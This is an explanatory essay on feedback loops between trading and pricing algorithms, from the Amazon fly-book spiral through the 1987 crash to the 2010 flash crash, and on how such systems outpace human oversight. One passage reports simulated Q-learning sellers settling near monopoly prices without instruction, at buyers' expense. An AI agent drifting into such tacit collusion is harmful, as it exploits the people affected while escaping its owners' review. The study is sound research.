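# Machine-to-machine economies: what happens when AI systems optimise against one another faster than people can judge the results

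## How algorithms come to respond to one another

A machine-to-machine economy is a market or other system of exchange in which software acts for both sides and responds mainly to other software. Stock exchanges are the best-studied example. A pension fund's program sells shares to a trading firm's program, and each bases its next order on what other programs have just done. Online shops whose prices follow their rivals' prices are another example. Since about 2023, agents built on language models have also begun to buy and negotiate. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or firm without approval of each step. People still write the software, own the goods and keep the profits, but they mostly take no part in the individual exchanges and may learn the results only after thousands of further exchanges have built on them.

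In ordinary automation, the machine acts on a world that does not adapt to it. Bottles do not change shape when a bottling machine gets faster, so an engineer can measure the error rate on Monday and expect much the same on Friday. A shop that tests a pricing program cannot expect its results to hold in the same way, because once the program starts cutting prices, rivals' programs cut theirs too, and market conditions are no longer those of the test.

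In *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, October 2011), the economist W. Brian Arthur described a traveller putting a frequent-flier card into an airport machine. In the three or four seconds before the boarding pass comes out, a chain of servers checks the flight, the seat, the security records and the aircraft's weight balance. Arthur saw all such traffic as a second economy that people design but do not run. Much of it involves no rivalry between programs, since a passport server does not change its answers to gain an advantage over an airline's server. Harder problems arise when programs belong to owners with different interests and each adjusts to the others' adjustments. People can still govern such a market from outside, and *Machine economies* (Hartwich, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes human involvement in the exchanges from human involvement in governance.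 On a modern stock exchange, for example, software does most of the trading while people write the rules.

### Two booksellers and a factor of 1.268

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's evolutionary biology lab at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page daily and reported the pattern in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

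Each rule made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. Eisen guessed that Bordeebook did not have a copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so it listed the book with a margin added and relied on its better customer ratings. This remains a guess because neither seller replied when CNN asked for comment for *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011).

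Together the two rules formed a feedback loop, in which one algorithm's output changes the input of others, whose responses return to the first. The loop gain is the factor by which one full turn of the loop multiplies a disturbance. For the booksellers it was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so every round added nearly 27% to the price. Starting from $50, the price after n rounds is 50 × 1.268ⁿ, which comes to about $540 after 10 rounds, $63,000 after 30 and $23.9 million after 55.

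The $50 starting price is an assumption, because nobody recorded where the climb began, but the formula closely fits the prices Eisen watched. On the day of the discovery, bordeebook's copy was priced at about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds of repricing give $23.7 million. According to CNN, he watched for ten days, from 8 to 18 April, and the price peaked on the 18th at $23,698,655.93.

A disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose two shops each charge $5 plus half the other's price, so both settle at $10. If an error raises one shop's price by $4, the rival raises its price by $2 in response, and the first shop's next price is only $1 too high. The gain is 0.25, and after three rounds the error has shrunk to about six cents.

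Engineers call feedback positive when the response pushes in the same direction as the original change, as it does for both pairs of shops, and negative when it pushes back. Negative feedback usually stabilises a system. For example, when a share price slips, programs set to buy at the lower price do so, and the price recovers. But the response can overshoot. If a $1 fall leads the programs to push the price $1.50 too high, and that leads them to push it $2.25 too low, the swings widen. Stability therefore depends on the size of the response as well as its direction, and the threshold is again a ratio of 1 between the response and the change that caused it.

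Someone evidently noticed on 19 April, when Profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's formula lowered its own price to $134.97 in response. The repair was only partial, however. A week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) found bordeebook asking $956.98 for a used copy while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67. Victor Rosenman, who ran the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that the sellers had made a very basic mistake, since a ceiling and a floor on the price would have stopped the spiral. He was surely right about this case, but a ceiling is easy to choose for a textbook, which everyone knows is not worth a million dollars, and much harder to choose for a share or a currency, whose correct price nobody knows in advance.

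### Four ways to lose sight of the results

Human evaluation means that a person or institution judges a system's effects in time to change them. The best-known reason it fails is that machines can act faster than people can judge the results. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that people may in theory be free to criticise what a machine does, yet "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes. Wiener also drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch but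 no way of knowing when to use it.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, apply this to AI agents in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect agents to make thousands of decisions in an instant, which would often make real-time human oversight impossible, and they conclude that guardrails must be in place beforehand. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs took part in a sudden collapse of American share prices.

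Speed does not explain the fly book's price, however. The loop ran once a day for weeks, and anyone who looked at the listing in that time could have stopped it. The more likely explanation is volume. Bordeebook had collected over 125,000 customer ratings in a year, and one obscure title among so many sales gets no attention. Rosenman put the limit of manual pricing at about 100 items. AI agents could make far more transactions than people can review. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running such agents on a blockchain, envisages contracts worth a tenth of a cent each and notes that no person could negotiate millions of them a day. Nobody could afford to check them all either, since a reviewer on $30 an hour who spends one second on each contract costs about eight times what the contract is worth. Firms can check a sample instead, which works tolerably for common errors but badly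 for a runaway price in one listing out of a hundred thousand, which can go unnoticed until it is very large.

An auditor who read only one bookseller's code could not have found the fault, even with unlimited time. A discount of 0.17% is harmless, and so is a markup of 27%. The fault arose from multiplying the two firms' numbers together. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines. They argue that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the humans or the machines alone. Tomašev and colleagues add that when the agents in a market have many owners, there may be no party with access to the state of the whole. The booksellers were an easy case here too, because there were only two of them and their prices were public. An outsider with a web browser could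 reconstruct both formulas. Eisen remarked that three or more sellers would have been harder to untangle.

A firm may know that its program needs checking and still be reluctant to pause it, because its rivals' programs keep running in the meantime. CNN reported that some repricing programs "purportedly" raised sales by up to 60% through automatic undercutting. That figure is weak evidence, but a seller who half believes it will not want to go back to setting prices by hand. Tomašev and colleagues predict the same pressure in bargaining between personal AI assistants, with users preferring assistants that negotiate at higher and higher frequency to get the best deal. The incentive is familiar, since a firm that holds back each price for an hour's review bears all the lost sales itself, while much of the benefit of a calmer market goes to others. Firms therefore have a reason to guard against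 their own losses, but less reason to prevent harm to others.

### What a delay costs

When a process does harm at a steady rate, the damage before anyone corrects it is the rate multiplied by the delay:

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Wiener described a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Wiener gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. The factory makes 20,000 unsaleable bottles a day at ten cents each, losing $2,000 a day. The owner takes 150 days to notice the unsold stock, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to shut the line down, so he loses $2,000 × 180, or $360,000. An off switch that worked at once would save him $20,000, while weekly stock counts that cut the time to notice to 7 days would save $286,000.

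If the factory ran a thousand times faster with the same loss per bottle, the loss would reach $360,000 in a little over four hours. To keep the damage where it was, the owner would have to notice, decide and act a thousand times faster too, and committees do not speed up that much. Part of the delay may even grow with experience, because people who have seen many small failures may notice another and decide that nothing needs doing. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), the report of a project that drew on more than 150 academics, warned of a "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to regard very rapid small crashes as ordinary until a disastrous one occurs.

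The formula gives too low a figure for loops with a gain above 1, because the rate itself rises while people deliberate. The booksellers' price doubled about every three days, so three more days of inattention raised it by about as much as all the weeks before.

### Programs that learn from the response

Profnath and bordeebook used fixed multipliers. Other programs change their own behaviour according to results, and a good deal of the research on them uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that learns a value for each action in each situation and comes to prefer the highest. The program keeps a table of numbers. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of what action a is worth in situation s, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. After every action it revises the entry:

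Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward just received is r, and s′ is the situation that follows. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry among the actions available in that new situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The whole bracket is the gap between the new estimate of the action's value and the table's existing entry. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally picks one at random because otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action yields a higher reward.

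Suppose a shop has two actions, a high price and a low price, and only ever faces one situation, so s can be omitted. Suppose also that α and γ are both 0.5 and both entries start at 0.

- The low price earns 4. Its entry becomes 0.5 × 4 = 2.
- A random trial of the high price earns 6. Its entry becomes 0.5 × (6 + 0.5 × 2) = 3.5, and the program now prefers the high price.
- A rival undercuts the shop, and the high price earns nothing. Its entry falls to 3.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 1.75 − 3.5) = 2.625. That is still above 2, so the high price stays.
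- The high price earns nothing again. Its entry falls to about 1.97, and the shop switches to the low price.

No entry in the table represents the rival, which affects the shop only through r. If the rival's program is also a Q-learner, the shop's switch to the low price changes the rewards from which the rival learns, and the rival's next move changes the shop's rewards in turn. The proof that Q-learning finds the best actions assumes that the environment's rules don't change. Two learners break that assumption, and Tomašev and colleagues accordingly describe systems of many agents as deeply non-stationary. Researchers mostly have to run the programs to find out where a given pair will settle, or whether it will settle at all.

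### Order books, and why the loops are worth having

Most of the evidence on such loops comes from financial exchanges, which use an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. Suppose the lowest offer to sell a share is $10.01, and the offers to buy are for 500 shares at $9.99, 300 at $9.98 and 1,000 at $9.90. Someone who must sell 600 shares at once gets $9.99 for the first 500 and $9.98 for the other 100, so the price hardly moves. Traders call this liquidity, the ability to buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that post offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference, here two cents a share, in return for the risk of holding shares that may lose value.

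Such a market works in large part because of feedback between programs. If the same share costs $10.00 on one exchange and $10.05 on another, an arbitrage program buys on the first and sells on the second, which raises the lower price and lowers the higher one until the gap no longer covers the cost of trading. This negative feedback corrects prices many times a day without anyone's attention. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that arbitrage algorithms remove mispricing and add liquidity, and that in experiments human traders behaved more rationally when algorithms were present, which made price bubbles smaller. But human traders may do worse in such markets, and programs that bid at random do not improve the markets.

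The Government Office for Science came to a similar view of real markets at a time when high-frequency programs, which trade in fractions of a second, accounted for about 30% of share trading in the UK and possibly over 60% in the United States. It found that liquidity had improved, trading costs had fallen for both small and large investors, and prices had become more efficient. It cautioned against overstating these improvements, and found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made markets more volatile. Ordinary repricing on Amazon seems similarly uneventful. Rosenman told CNN that prices there changed all the time but never drastically, and that a book's price would probably change by pennies. Case histories overrepresent extreme cases such as the $23 million textbook, because newspapers don't report loops that close a five-cent gap.

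The Government Office for Science worried about how liquidity might behave under stress. High-frequency firms had taken over most market making from designated specialists. They typically worked with little capital, held few shares and had no obligation to keep trading when a market came under strain. In the example above, suppose that the 500 shares at $9.99 and the 300 at $9.98 are a market maker's buy orders, and that its program cancels them after a bad minute. The same sale of 600 shares now takes the price from $10.00 to $9.90, a fall of ten cents instead of two, and every program that sells in response to falling prices receives a signal five times as large. The loop gain of a market can therefore stay well below 1 for years, then rise above it within minutes when buyers withdraw.

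## Program trading and the first software markets, 1987 to 2002

In October 1987, institutions that sold shares by formula ran out of buyers. Between the close on Tuesday 13 October and the close on Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 31%. On Monday alone it lost 508 points, or 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan gave a commission under Nicholas Brady 60 days to find out what had happened. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced the sharpness of the fall to a handful of large sellers, above all those using a strategy called portfolio insurance.

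### A rule that is safe for one fund

Portfolio insurance is a rule for holding fewer shares as their price falls and more as it rises. Despite the name, there is no insurer and no payout. A computer model derived from stock option analysis calculates how to split the portfolio between shares and cash at each level of the market. Under a typical model, a 10% fall meant selling more than 20% of the portfolio.

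Suppose a pension fund holds $100 million in shares and the market drops 10%. The fund then sells a fifth of its shares, which leaves it with $72 million in shares and $18 million in cash. If the market falls another 20%, the fund loses $14.4 million instead of the $18 million it would have lost without selling, and even less if it keeps selling as prices fall.

This works for one fund because a sale of $18 million hardly moves the market. But by October 1987 the strategy covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. At the lower figure, a 1% fall in the market required sales of about $1.2 billion. If sales of that size pushed prices down by more than 1%, the loop gain was above 1 and each fall would require a larger sale than the last. At the start of the year, the same 1% fall would have required less than $300 million of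 sales, so the gain had roughly quadrupled, other things being equal, even if no fund changed its formula.

The strategy also encouraged funds to take more risk. Pension managers bought more shares in the rising market because they expected to be able to sell quickly if it fell. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity" because each fund could sell easily only if the others were not selling too.

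### From Chicago to New York

Most portfolio insurers sold index futures rather than the shares themselves, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. An index future is a contract whose value follows a standard basket of shares, such as the S&P 500. The futures traded in Chicago and the shares mostly in New York, and index arbitrage linked the two markets. When selling pushed the futures below the price of the basket, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold the shares, often through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system. This closed the gap between the two prices but passed the selling on to New York.

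The slide began on Wednesday 14 October, after news that the American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion worse than markets had expected and that members of Congress were filing a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Shortly after midday, portfolio insurers sold futures, arbitrageurs sold $300 million of shares in an hour, and the Dow dropped 45 points. By Friday's close the market was down 10%. The insurers' formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had made less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly and still learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that there was a backlog of sales, and some sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

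On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sent 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million, to New York to be sold before it stopped at about 2 p.m.

Around the same time, delays in DOT led many arbitrageurs, whose trades had carried the selling into the share market, to stop trading. Shares in New York rallied briefly, but without the arbitrageurs' buying, the futures fell to 20 index points below the shares. That discount made shares look expensive and scared off buyers. The fall then got worse, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

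On Tuesday, the futures exchange suspended trading at 12:15 p.m., and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After the futures reopened, it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Companies then announced that they would buy back their own shares, and the market recovered. Other news was arriving at the same time, so the effect of the halt cannot be isolated, but the episode supported the task force's case for coordinated halts and price limits, the circuit breakers that exchanges first adopted after 1987.

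### Did the formulas cause the crash?

The strongest evidence against the portfolio insurers is that they sold far more than they bought. Among the large institutions that the task force sampled, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares on the Monday and bought $1.9 billion. The insurers sold less, $1.7 billion, but bought only $0.4 billion.

Staff at the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, disagreed with what they called the cascade theory. Their report (CFTC, 1988) argued that the interaction of insurance and arbitrage explained at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, which resulted from a change in the market's equilibrium level rather than causing it. On this view, prices fell because investors had decided that shares were worth less. Some evidence supports this, since shares had been very expensive by historical standards in August, and the 1929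 crash happened without computers. London was also down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, although some of that selling came from American fund managers trying to get out ahead of the rush at home.

The two accounts partly answer different questions. High valuations and bad news may explain why prices fell, and the formulas may explain why they fell so far in one day. The remaining disagreement is about how much of Monday's 22.6% fall would have happened without the formulas. Measuring the loop gain would settle much of this, but it depends on how far each extra billion dollars of sales moved prices. That effect cannot be isolated in the trading records because other investors were selling on the same news.

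Some of the signals were also wrong. On Monday morning many shares had not begun trading, so the published indices still included their Friday prices and the futures looked much cheaper than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares because of this apparent gap, received less than they expected, and then rushed to buy futures, which set off a brief rally. The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, published that spring, found similar distortions at several points over the two days. The exchange, like its regulator, had reason to defend futures trading, but the task force described Monday's opening in much the same way. In September, Joseph Grundfest (1988), a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested that the conflicting analyses called to mind Zatoichi, the blind samurai of Japanese film.

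### A price war among simulated sellers

In 1987 the investigators had to reconstruct the loop from trading records. About a decade later, a group at IBM Research tried to find such loops before the markets existed. They studied shopbots, which compare sellers' prices for a buyer, and pricebots, which Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro defined in *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics* as agents that use algorithms to set prices in pursuit of profit. The online shop Books.com already used a simple pricebot, which automatically undercut the lowest price among Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders.

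Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated five sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. The maximum prices buyers will pay are spread evenly between $0 and $1. A quarter of the buyers check one seller at random, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five. If all the sellers charge 50 cents, half the buyers purchase and each seller earns 5 cents per potential buyer, the most each could earn in a cartel.

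Now let each seller choose whatever price earns most until somebody else moves. The researchers called this the "myoptimal" rule, short for myopically optimal.

1. One seller cuts its price to 49 cents. It wins all the buyers who compare five prices, two-fifths of those who compare two and a fifth of those who check one, or 65% of the market. Its profit jumps from 5 cents per potential buyer to about 16.
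2. The others do the same sum and undercut it in turn. Each step down is profitable for whoever takes it.
3. At about 2 cents, having the lowest price earns only 1.25 cents per potential buyer. A seller that returns to 50 cents keeps just the 5% of buyers who find it at random and look no further, but it also earns 1.25 cents from them.
4. Below that point one seller therefore jumps to 50 cents. The rest now have a high price to undercut, and the war starts again.

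(The paper gives the undercutter's share as 80%, but its mix of buyers implies 65%, which also reproduces its turning point of 1.96 cents.) This market has no stable price, and the sellers earned 3.37 cents on average. Sellers with a cruder rule earned more, averaging 3.87 cents. They used no information about buyers or rivals and kept moving their price in one direction until profits fell.

The cruder rule could not last, however. When one of five sellers using it switched to undercutting, its profit rose to 6.9 cents and the others' fell to about 2.25. Each seller had a reason to switch, but once all had switched, they earned less than before. Among undercutters, the one that repriced fastest made the most, so Kephart and colleagues expected an arms race and worked out how it might affect a shopbot. If Amazon checked a million titles a day, Barnes & Noble might check them every hour and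 Borders every ten minutes, until the shopbot faced over a billion requests a day from sellers who would never buy anything.

### When the sellers learned to look ahead

Sellers that undercut each other ignored how their rivals would respond. The IBM group therefore tried Q-learning, which also counts later profits, in a market with two sellers. Against a "myoptimal" rival, which considered only immediate profit, the learner undercut as usual until the rival's price fell below 19.6 cents. It then dropped its price straight to 3.7 cents and the rival returned to 50, so both avoided the least profitable part of the price war. The learner's average profit rose from 8.92 to 10.89 cents, and the rival's rose to 10.76.

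When both sellers were learning, neither faced a fixed opponent, and their strategies never quite settled if future profits mattered enough. But the price wars became very short. In the run the researchers showed, prices stayed at 44 cents or above, and the sellers earned 12.54 and 11.71 cents, together 97% of what a monopolist could have made.

Kephart and colleagues called this outcome "mutually beneficial". It benefited the sellers, but buyers paid close to the monopoly price for something that cost nothing to produce, even though no one had told the programs to cooperate. The group was mainly looking for a way to stop price wars, and economists later studied learned pricing as a problem in its own right. Price wars could also hurt buyers. In a related simulation, brokers chose which categories of news to sell and what to charge, and during price wars they crowded into the most profitable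 categories. Readers with less popular interests sometimes found nothing on offer, so buyers as a whole could lose even though some prices were lower.

### Bidding agents against people

All these sellers were simulated, and it was not obvious that a program could compete with people. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) put programs and people in the same market. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers may name a price or accept someone else's at any time, as on a stock exchange. In the laboratory method, which goes back to the economist Vernon Smith, each buyer has a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and traders earn the difference between their limit and the price they agree on. If a buyer with a limit of $1.50 pays $1.00 to a seller with a limit of 20 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents and the seller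 80.

Six software agents traded against six people, half of them buyers and half sellers, and the agents made 7% more money, according to the Foresight Institute's *Software agents make better commodities traders*, which summarises a New Scientist story. Das and colleagues also reported that agents consistently gained significantly more, which surprised them because markets made up only of people or only of agents had come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. Prices in the mixed market also stayed far from equilibrium, which had not happened in either kind of unmixed market.

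De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, followed up the contest with newer agents, which again did better than the human traders. With two colleagues, they then changed the design so that orders arrived gradually. Traders in the earlier experiments had received all their orders at once, which rarely happens in a real market. Under the new design the agents were less clearly superior, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the British government. The review suggests that the agents' lead came mainly from speed. That weakens any claim that the agents had better judgement, though a firm deciding whether to use them may not care why they win.

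### Kephart's information economy

Kephart saw the auctions as one step in a larger argument. In *Software agents and the route to the information economy* (2002), he wrote that people were "on the verge of losing their status as the sole economic species". If agents traded better than people, he argued, their owners would use them widely. Agents would then deal mostly with other agents, and effects such as price-war cycles would spread from simulations to the economy. He and his colleagues had predicted in 2000 that billions of agents would be trading within about a decade. The agents would work as miniature businesses, buying network capacity or data, turning it into something more useful and selling it on, often to other agents. They would charge fees because software customers would not look at advertisements.

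The group's timetable was far off, but its list of likely faults proved more accurate, and it thought design could deal with several of them. A shopbot could charge sellers a fraction of a cent per query, so that they would stop asking once another check cost more than it was worth. Two shops that each waited to see the other's price before setting their own could fall into an endless loop, which a reverse auction would avoid by making sellers bid for each customer. A program that searched for the best price could get stuck when its customers' opinions changed, and the researchers fixed this by having it occasionally retest old results.

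Later, in the real market for search advertising, advertisers' programs kept adjusting their bids, which rose and collapsed in a sawtooth pattern and overloaded the search engines' systems. According to Harvard Magazine, the cycles settled after Google began charging the winning advertiser the next-highest bid instead of its own, because advertisers then had less to gain from guessing what rivals would do.

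Other problems had no such remedy. A shopbot with a monopoly on price information could force sellers' prices down to almost nothing, then keep nearly all the savings by charging buyers for price comparisons. The group's main answer to price wars was to give sellers foresight through Q-learning, but this was hard to extend beyond two sellers because the program needed an entry for every combination of prices. With 100 possible prices, two sellers require 10,000 entries and five require 10 billion. In 2000 the researchers were only beginning to test approximations with three sellers.

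## The flash crash and trading too fast for people, 2005 to 2013

By 2010, programs had taken over much of the trading on exchanges, though the billions of trading agents that IBM's researchers had predicted had not appeared. Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005, contributed to this shift. It generally barred trades at prices worse than the best quote on any American exchange, so a new exchange could win orders by showing a slightly better price. Trading in each share spread across many venues, and only software could follow them all.

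Trading in the most important index future, the E-mini, stayed in one place, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or a little over $50,000 in May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. Over 15,000 accounts took part, but on the first three days about 15 high-frequency accounts generated a third of the volume. They bought and sold all day and never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Nearly 200 slower market makers together never held more than 1,500. The busiest firms could therefore pass contracts along very quickly but could hold only a few thousand.

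### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The Greek debt crisis had already unsettled markets by the afternoon of 6 May. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. These figures come from a joint report that staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of the report's summary and noted that many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which the regulators did not name.

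At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least this large using manual trading and several algorithms that took price and time into account as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

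The rule makes some sense, because high volume usually means many buyers, and a large seller attracts less notice among them. But volume counts trades, so a contract that passes through five firms in a minute counts five times even if nobody wants to keep it.

The first buyers probably included high-frequency firms, long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, as had happened in 1987. The high-frequency firms built up about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual limit, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold 2,000 of them. The E-mini fell 3% in those four minutes.

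Meanwhile volume was rising fast. Traders exchanged about 74,000 contracts between 2:30 and 2:35 and 248,000 between 2:40 and 2:45, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days later by CME Group, the exchange's owner. A program that sells 9% of volume would sell about 6,600 contracts in the first period and 22,300 in the second. The fund company's algorithm was therefore selling faster as buyers disappeared.

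Some of the extra volume came from high-frequency firms trading among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but ended up with only 200 more than they started with. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. A seller aiming for 9% of the previous minute's volume would raise its next target by about 2,400 contracts because of this trading, although the trading added almost no demand.

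The loop gain depends on how much trading each sale sets off. If every contract the algorithm sells leads to five trades in the next minute, the algorithm sells another 0.45 contracts, and the effect fades. If each contract led to more than 11 trades, the gain would exceed 1 and the sale would accelerate by itself. The true multiple is hard to establish because other people were trading on the same bad news. In his lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle concluded more cautiously that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

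The shortage of final buyers is easier to measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the fund company, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was at least five times the most that high-frequency firms and market makers had held together at any point in the four days. Arbitrageurs and other traders bought most of these contracts, but only at lower prices. The price dropped another 1.7% in the last 15 seconds, and by 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level.

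### Five seconds, and shares at a penny

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. If the next batch of them would push the price more than six index points, the exchange's software suspends trades for five seconds, then reopens with an auction. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and this one gave buyers' orders time to collect. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

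The pause very likely helped, because the price turned exactly when it occurred, although one episode cannot show what would have happened without it. Five seconds is too short for anyone to assess the market, so the pause must have worked mainly by giving programs time to place new orders. The market remained fragile. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported from a CFTC staff presentation that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal but the order book stayed much thinner than before.

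The worst of the crash in the stock market came next. Many firms that normally supplied liquidity had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. When the systems stopped, staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the firm had reached its risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades and leave it with half of a transaction. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A few firms switched to manual trading but could handle only some of their usual stocks, because volume in many stocks had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number withdrew from the market altogether.

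All of this was the kind of human evaluation that safety rules try to ensure. It was prudent for each firm, but it meant that buyers left the market together, much as portfolio insurers had sold together in 1987.

Sell orders that arrived in the gap were matched with stub quotes, placeholder prices far from the market that let a firm meet its duty to quote without really wanting to trade. The New York Stock Exchange switched to slower trading at 2:46:10 in Accenture, a consulting company whose shares normally cost around $40. Orders went instead to other venues that were still trading normally, and at 2:47:54 somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent. The futures had already been recovering for more than two minutes. Some other shares sold for $100,000 each.

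Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. But over 98% of all shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices. The Dow, which had been down about 1,000 points, finished the day down 348.

### The dispute over causes

According to the regulators, one large automated sale set off the collapse in an already stressed market, and other programs interacting with it then drained liquidity. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million, and less than 9% of volume even while the order was running. The 1.3% figure is weak evidence because the fund company didn't spread its order over the day, and by 2:45 what mattered was how many contracts traders would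 buy and keep.

The exchange could have made a better argument from the timing of the sales. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, so it sold most of the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while the price was climbing. It did no visible harm once buyers had returned. The order may well have been necessary for so deep a fall that afternoon, but it was clearly not sufficient.

CME Group also described its futures as a moderating influence because they traded in a narrower range than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. That claim fits badly with the order books when prices were lowest. The E-mini had fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders left, and SPY had the equivalent of 1,200. The futures market was normally far deeper, but it had lost over 99% of its buy orders, while SPY had lost about three-quarters. The exchange also blamed uncoordinated safeguards at the different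 stock venues for what happened to shares such as Accenture, and that claim has more support. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later research by Ananth Madhavan, which found that the exchange-traded funds (baskets that trade like a single share) that hit stub quotes had trading spread over relatively many venues.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern during the crash, while the slower market makers did not. In normal conditions, high-frequency traders bought in the same seconds as the price rose and sold as it fell. When they were net buyers in one second, the price tended to rise in the next and stay higher for at least 20 seconds, which suggests that they were buying from slower traders who had not yet updated their offers. The market makers mostly did the opposite, buying as the price fell.

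Some people take this as a defence of high-frequency trading, and it partly is. The firms did not set out to attack the market, and Kyle argues that their holdings were too small to have caused the crash or prevented it. On an ordinary day, other traders readily buy the 2,000 contracts, but a firm that always sells quickly when it reaches its holding limit will also sell into a collapse. The study measures how holdings and prices moved together, not whether one caused the other. It is also not an independent check on the regulators, because their staff drew on an early version of it.

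Even the facts about the sell order were disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, so it could not have pushed the price down by selling into existing bids. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen later studied the order and found that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

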